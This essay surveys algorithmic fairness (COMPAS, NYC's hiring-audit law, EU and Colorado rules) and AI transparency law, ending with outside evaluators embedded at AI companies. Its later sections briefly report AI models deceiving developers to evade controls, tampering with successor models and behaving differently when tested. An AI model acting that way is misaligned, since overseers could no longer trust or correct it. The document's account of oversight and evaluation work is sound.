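Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A and only a fifth of group B will reoffend.

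| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (60% of those who will reoffend) | 300 | 120 |
| All flags (of which 60% are correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as such a person in group B, even though a flag is right 60 percent of the time in both groups. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 10 percent, the tool could wrongly flag only 50 people in that group. If it still caught 300 reoffenders there, a flag would be right 86 percent of the time in group A but 60 percent in group B, and a judge would have reason to treat the same flag differently by group. If group A's flags still had to be right 60 percent of the time, the tool could catch only 75 of the group's 500 reoffenders.

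In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. The first, calibration, is that in each group, 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent reoffend, and so on for every other score. The second is that people who will reoffend have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who will not reoffend do too. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to human judges, and it would hold even if the true probability of reoffending were known for every kind of person.

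### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows whether COMPAS was fair. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one measure over another, and Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

The difference in base rates doesn't explain all of the gap that ProPublica found, either. COMPAS missed 48 percent of white reoffenders and 28 percent of black ones, and the identity did not require that difference. If it had missed 37 percent of both, with the same predictive values, the false positive rates would have been about 39 percent for black defendants and 28 percent for white defendants, instead of 45 and 23. That would have halved the gap. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone could have built such a tool from the same information.

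One reply to the theorems is that exact equality is unnecessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let the false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value each differ between groups by up to five percentage points. They found many combinations within these limits when base rates differ by less than 20 points, and noted that differences of 10 to 15 points are common. In Broward County, where base rates differed by 12 points, a tool could have predictive values of 65 and 60 percent for black and white defendants, false negative rates of 50 and 45 percent, and false positive rates of about 29 and 24 percent.

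This is a good reply to the claim that the theorems make fairness hopeless, but a combination that is arithmetically possible may still be hard to achieve. Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for selections that met the limits, using people's actual outcomes, which a working tool doesn't have. Even with that information, they found no suitable selection of any size for one Ukrainian school exam, where the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones. Someone also has to choose the tolerance, and in Broward County five percentage points amounts to about 90 of the black defendants who did not reoffend.

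Another reply is to choose the measure that suits the context. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that uses a tool to offer tutoring to students at risk of failing. The worst mistake in that case is to overlook a student who needs help, so the false negative rate matters most. When a flag can put someone in jail, the false positive rate matters more. Chouldechova thought that equal selection rates could suit hiring and admissions but were hard to justify for predicting crime. Choosing by context settles some cases, but it wouldn't have settled the one in Florida, where people agreed on the context and disagreed about whether to put defendants' interests or the score's usefulness to judges first.

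A court can also change what happens to the people the tool flags. Chouldechova showed that, if high-risk people receive one penalty and everyone else a lighter one, the average gap in penalties between the groups, among people who will not reoffend, equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the example above, if a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve 3.6 months more on average than their counterparts in group B. If a flag adds one month, the difference is about nine days. If it brings drug treatment or help finding work, a wrong flag may even benefit the person. Base rates can change too. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that the theorems treat them as fixed, while people may behave differently depending on how a system makes decisions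 about them.

Developers can't avoid the choice by testing a tool against every proposed measure. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved that no finite list of tests can certify a tool as fair. Each test compares some average between two groups, and if the groups' data differ at all, they will always fail some other comparison. Removing everything that distinguishes the groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, doesn't help much, because when base rates differ, this also removes everything useful for prediction. However, under the theorem any difference between the groups counts as potential unfairness, and many of the failed comparisons wouldn't matter to anyone. People still have to decide which comparisons matter, and Matsui Smola and Smola trace that debate back to 1960s research on educational and employment tests.

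### New York City chooses a formula

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

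The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which could include any software that ranks applicants for a recruiter. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in rules it adopted in April 2023. An employer now needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. A company that gives a software score and an interview equal weight can decide that the law doesn't apply. Researchers led by Lara Groves studied the public comments on the rules and found that industry lobbying shaped the definition, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

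For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Auditors do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The formula tests for equal selection rates, unlike both measures in the COMPAS dispute. It is also practical because auditors don't need to know who would have been good at the job, which an employer rarely learns about people it turned away.

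American employment law uses the ratio in the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than another, but it does not decide whether an employer has broken the law. Local Law 144 takes the ratio from this rule but sets no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.2, and keep using the tool. The council therefore did not have to decide how much inequality is too much. A rejected candidate could still use a low ratio in a discrimination suit, which gives employers a reason to worry about low ratios and also a reason not to publish them.

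While writing the rules, the city changed its formula for tools that score candidates without selecting them. An early draft compared the groups' average scores, but the final version compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked for the audit company Holistic AI, argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that both formulas can miss bias. For example, half of the men and half of the women might score above the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1, while nearly all of the top tenth are men. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would interview almost no women.

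Even this simple formula left room for interpretation. The law compares each group with the most selected group, so the ratio can never exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 percent of them, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, the rules also leave open whether the auditor should test only the software or the whole hiring process around it.

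### What the audits revealed

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent). The title refers to the fact that nobody outside a company can tell why it has posted no audit. The company may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

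Wright and colleagues found that 96 percent of the impact ratios they collected from published audits were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. The two findings are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. Employers decide whether to publish, and those with bad results have the most reason not to, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

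In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the true ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined. That assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

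Employers could also pool their data with other companies that used the same tool, so the audit on a company's website might contain little or no information about its own hiring. The law allowed auditors to use test data when there was too little real data. At least one audit used random numbers as the applicants' scores, which seem to reveal nothing about how a hiring tool treats applicants. One vendor nevertheless wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases."

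Groves and her colleagues interviewed people who worked under the law, including auditors. The auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed from employers and the companies that sold the tools. They also worried that the law was loose enough to let a dishonest company select favorable data, or meet the requirements while defeating their purpose. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law requires nothing further of an employer whose audit finds a disparity, and that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months.

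In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the city found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 in the same group. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on DCI Consulting's blog. The firm expects stricter enforcement, and would benefit from it because it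 conducts many bias audits under the law. The city council also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

More enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more audits, and probably more complete ones. Bias alone still wouldn't make a tool illegal under the law, which sets no limit on how biased a tool may be.

### The European Union regulates the data

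Article 10 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the data that developers use to build and test high-risk systems, including those that employers use for recruitment, but the Act doesn't prescribe a fairness formula. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible," free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent them. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these phrases into technical instructions, but their work is late.

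Good data would fix some problems. A tool that learned mostly from men's job applications may judge women's badly, and a more representative sample should help. But good data can't remove the conflict between fairness measures, because the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues holds even when a tool has perfect information about each kind of person's chances. A developer could comply fully with Article 10 and still have to choose between equal error rates and equal predictive value.

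In Europe, courts ultimately make that choice. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains that EU law addresses discrimination rather than statistical fairness, and that judges assess it case by case. They ask whether a practice puts someone at a particular disadvantage because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. A practice that does so may still be legal if it has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Passing or failing a statistical test therefore doesn't determine whether a tool is legal.

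This approach resembles Sunstein's advice to reason from particular cases, and it lets the law consider circumstances that no formula includes. But it gives developers little guidance before a case arises, and some harms may never reach a judge. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that EU discrimination law protects only people with characteristics on a fixed list, while an algorithm can disadvantage groups that match none of them. The EU's highest court has not explicitly recognized discrimination against people who belong to two protected groups at once, such as older women. To find out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, a developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity, but European data protection law generally discourages companies from collecting it. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, subject to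 strict safeguards.

### Colorado tries "reasonable care"

Colorado took a third approach in its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 despite reservations. The act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. It also required annual assessments of each system's effects.

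"Reasonable care" is a standard in Sunstein's sense, since it leaves most of its content to be decided later. American courts have long applied the same words to doctors and drivers, guided by many earlier cases. They had no such cases for hiring algorithms, so a company could not be sure how much testing was enough. A supporter could answer that courts would work this out over time, as they had for cars.

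Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. Legislators had delayed it from February to June 30, 2026, after failing to agree on how to amend it. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block it, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. On April 27, a judge approved an agreement that the state's attorney general would not enforce the law while the challenge was pending (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*). Governor Polis signed the replacement on May 14, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

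Colorado kept its AI law's transparency requirements but stopped trying to define a fair algorithm. The new law drops both the duty of reasonable care and the annual assessments. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, describes the change as removing "vague standards." Companies must instead document their tools, tell people when an automated system is involved in an important decision, and give them certain rights, including human review. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The state's existing civil rights laws now govern discrimination, as DLA Piper (2026) notes.

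The new law still has some vague wording. It applies when a tool is used to "materially influence" a decision, which raises much the same question as New York's "substantially assist or replace." The argument over that phrase began again when the attorney general's office published draft rules in October 2026. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the rules would presume a material influence in more cases than the statute allows. The Chamber also wanted at least another year before the duties applied. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replied that nobody had defined these and that the promise did not bind future enforcement. The complaint has some force, though the Chamber, as a business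 lobby, may want the delay more than it wants precise rules.

### Washington rejects the premise

New York, the European Union and Colorado disagreed about how to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Since 2025, the US federal government has disputed whether unequal results are discrimination.

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying the same practice to everyone when it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in 1971, in a case against Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company. The company had required a high school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more black applicants than white ones, and the company could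 not show that they were related to the work. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991.

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as possible. He argued that these rules push employers to discriminate by balancing their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for organizations that receive federal money. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so individuals can still sue. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and got none. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age-discrimination claim, which relied on disparate impact, to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

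Another order, in July 2025, required federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that makes AI less accurate, and cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and the American Founding Fathers. The companies that tuned such systems had presumably thought they were reducing bias. Both sides say they want AI to be fair and accuse each other of bias.

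A third order, in December 2025, directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that the ban might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. In July 2026 the administration issued a proposal aimed at ideology in state AI laws. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal mentioned the Colorado ban, which the state had already repealed.

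The claim about false results is partly right. When base rates differ, equalizing selection rates or error rates may require lowering one group's scores or raising another's, so that the same score no longer means the same thing for both groups. A person who wanted an accurate forecast could reasonably call that a distortion. But many remedies for disparate impact don't involve changing a forecast. Duke Power could have dropped its diploma requirement without losing any useful information about who could do the job. A hiring tool that penalizes résumé gaps may likewise exclude many mothers without predicting much about their work, and removing that factor could make the tool more accurate and more equal. Only evidence about the particular tool can show whether a remedy would distort its forecasts, and an impact ratio alone doesn't provide that evidence.

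An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.75 therefore risks a lawsuit whether or not it acts. Rejected women may sue for disparate impact if it does nothing, and rejected men may sue for disparate treatment if it adjusts the tool to select more women. New Haven, Connecticut, faced a similar problem when white firefighters did much better than black ones on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The white firefighters sued instead, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four.

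## Transparency: who must disclose what, and to whom, 2018 to 2026

Some disputes over fairness depended on who could see the evidence. ProPublica could check COMPAS because it obtained Broward County's records, while outsiders could not tell why so few New York companies had posted an audit. Almost every list of AI principles calls for transparency, but the word is used for at least five things, and they benefit different people.

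| What people may mean | Who benefits most | Who pays | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Customers, voters, readers | Companies that run chatbots or publish AI-made content | Persuasion that works better in disguise |
| Explaining a decision | The person refused a loan or a job | The company that made the decision | Trade secrets, other people's privacy |
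| Documenting a system for its user | The hospital or employer that bought it | The developer | Trade secrets, fear of liability |
| Publishing facts about a model | Researchers, copyright holders, rival developers | The developer | Trade secrets, lawsuits over training data, security |
| Opening a company to outside examiners | The examiners and, through their reports, the public | The developer, and sometimes the examiners | Security, trade secrets, staff confidentiality |

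A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. If a bank published the full code of its credit model, researchers and rival banks would learn a lot, but a customer denied a loan would probably learn nothing useful.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

In May 2018 Google played a recording of its Duplex assistant phoning a hair salon to book an appointment. The software said "mm-hmm" at the right moment, and the woman who answered apparently had no idea she was talking to a machine. After an outcry, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. A few months later, California passed a law against bots that hide what they are, but it applies only when they do so to sell something or influence a vote.

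Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, is much broader. Developers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them, using methods that are reliable "as far as this is technically feasible." The Act tells developers to take the costs into account, unlike the American workplace law of 1970, which used similar words. Systems already on the market got a few extra months to add the marks.

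Few companies openly oppose this kind of transparency, because it is easy to provide. The arguments are about exceptions. For example, a publisher that uses AI to write about matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act doesn't specify how careful the review has to be, so a website might claim the exception after only a glance at the text.

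### The right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as refusing credit. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved." The regulation mentions an explanation of the particular decision only in its preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duties of its own.

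In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would create a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final version kept it only in the preamble. In their view, Article 15 required only a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before it had decided anyone's case. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision, and that a generic description would not allow this.

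The drafting history suggests that negotiators left the text ambiguous on purpose. Those who wanted the right could cite the preamble, and those who opposed it could say that the preamble was not binding.

Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, also proposed "counterfactual explanations", which companies could give without revealing how their models work. A bank would tell a rejected loan applicant what would have changed the result, for example that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000.

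Courts gradually settled the dispute in favor of the people asking for explanations. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ordered Uber to explain why it had cut off several drivers whom its software had linked to fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. It also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding the information. Uber did not fully comply, and in October a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

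In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on that score. The ruling closed a loophole much like the one that lets some New York City employers avoid bias audits.

The Court ruled on the explanation itself on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough about how the check worked, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the decision declined to do so. CK went to court again, and the Viennese judges asked the Court of Justice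 what "meaningful information" requires.

The Court held that a company must explain, concisely and in easily understood terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, but telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. This resembles the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed, even though they had denied that the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation.

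Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected this automatic exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must now show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

The ruling still leaves companies some freedom. A credit model may use hundreds of inputs, and there may be many ways to turn a refusal into an approval, such as earning more, moving house or waiting two years. A company could choose to mention the one least embarrassing to it. The right also covers only decisions that software makes more or less alone. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap for high-risk systems by letting people ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if an employee made the final choice. Under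 both laws, people have to know about the right and ask, and few will go to court over something as small as a phone contract.

### Documents for buyers, regulators and the public

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to give instructions to the organization that uses it, such as a hospital. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks, how staff can oversee it and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. These duties do not apply yet. When they do, a hospital should be better able to tell when to distrust a diagnosis, but the patient will not receive the instructions.

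Organizations that build on another company's model often can't get this kind of information. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) proposes that they test their own application instead of trying to inspect the developer, because there they can keep logs, observe real users and measure harm to actual groups. This is sensible advice for a hospital or a bank, but it wouldn't help with dangers that arise within the developer's company before anyone has built an application.

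Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

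The summary of training data caused the most conflict. Authors and publishers wanted to know whether developers had used their works. Developers replied that their choice of data was a trade secret, and they presumably knew that a detailed list would help people sue them. As a compromise, the Act's preamble calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and that respects trade secrets.

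In July 2025 the Commission published a template that specified what these words require. Developers must name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer. Developers report the size of their data only in broad ranges, and the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words). This is enough for a newspaper to find out whether a developer scraped its site heavily, but usually not for a novelist to learn whether a particular book was in the data.

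The same month, the Commission received a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter consists mainly of a form that marks who may see each item. Regulators can ask for details such as the computing power and energy used in training. Companies that build on the model get a shorter list and can expect answers to further questions within 14 days. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information, so they can follow the chapter while telling the public very little.

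OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is optional, but Article 53 still applies to both companies, so they have to show in some other way that they comply. xAI also sued to block a California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law.

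### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers led from Stanford University have scored how much developers publish about their main models. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, and a developer gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses the information. Some indicators concern what goes into a model, such as its data, the wages of people who label the data, and energy use. Others concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, or what happens after release, such as how many people use it.

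| Edition | Developers | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, an open research project) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

The average score rose quickly and then fell sharply, but the editions are not directly comparable because the index changed between them. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and many disclosed information they had never published. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 75, but OpenAI rose only from 48 to 49, so the new method did not automatically raise scores.

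In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators, making some more demanding, and assessed a different group of developers. Nine developers appeared in both of the last two editions, and their average score fell from about 55 to 49, much less than the overall drop of 17 points. Most of the overall drop came from replacing fairly open organizations such as BigCode with secretive ones such as Midjourney and xAI. Still, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, more than the change of indicators is likely to explain.

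IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and it does not compete to build the most capable model. OpenAI and Google have more secrets that rivals would like to know. The index also gives points for disclosure alone, so a developer that reports alarming test results scores as well as one that reports reassuring results, and nobody checks most of the statements for accuracy.

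### California and New York require safety disclosures

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident involving their models could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If they make a major change to the framework, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

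The law requires companies to state what they will do and makes it illegal for them to do something else, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety. The public can check companies' conduct against these statements, but companies also have a reason to promise less or to promise it vaguely.

In an early dispute over California's SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The Midas Project couldn't take the question to court, because only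 the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
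- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident covers theft only narrowly. If spies copied a company's best model and used it quietly, this law would not require the company to report it until someone was hurt. Deception is the only kind of incident that doesn't require actual harm, but a company can dispute whether an episode materially increased the risk.

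The public will learn little about individual incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

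New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the prohibition. New York's law still differs in that it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Agreeing on disclosure across two states proved much easier than agreeing within New York on when a model is too dangerous to release.

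### Examiners inside the companies

Under all of these laws, the company writes the documents. Outside groups have tested models too, but usually without working inside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and had these groups test GPT-5 for deception, hacking and help with laboratory work. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, considers such testing insufficient. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could do serious damage inside a company long before its release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't see, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

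In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. They agreed on the principle, but nobody had settled what such access included. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no established way to fund them.

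Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be accountable to the public but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

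Anthropic compared the evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The examiners' agencies can order a bank to change its practices, but the examiners generally keep their reports confidential. METR can publish its reports but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on November 5, made it clearer how much METR can publish. It assesses how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and gives its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than a list of predefined categories. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted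 evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's August report. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had little reason to want that published, so it probably mattered that the company could not veto publication.

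The public and private versions of the August report also differed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had made the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." The public statement was defensible, but most readers would have imagined a number well below 1.97, and only someone who had seen both versions could correct them.

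OpenAI followed a month later, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements, which are narrower than METR's arrangement with Anthropic. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already published principles for outside assessors in September, including that they should give a company time to fix problems before publishing them.

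| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
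| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two public reports | One public report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it and applies the categories itself | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

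Both of OpenAI's assessors can tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo also can't publish a claim based on what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a passage from Apollo's announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule might prevent errors, since an engineer may misremember something, but it could also make it hard to use a worried employee's account of a problem that left no written record.

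Under one of OpenAI's other two agreements, METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Under the other, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work.

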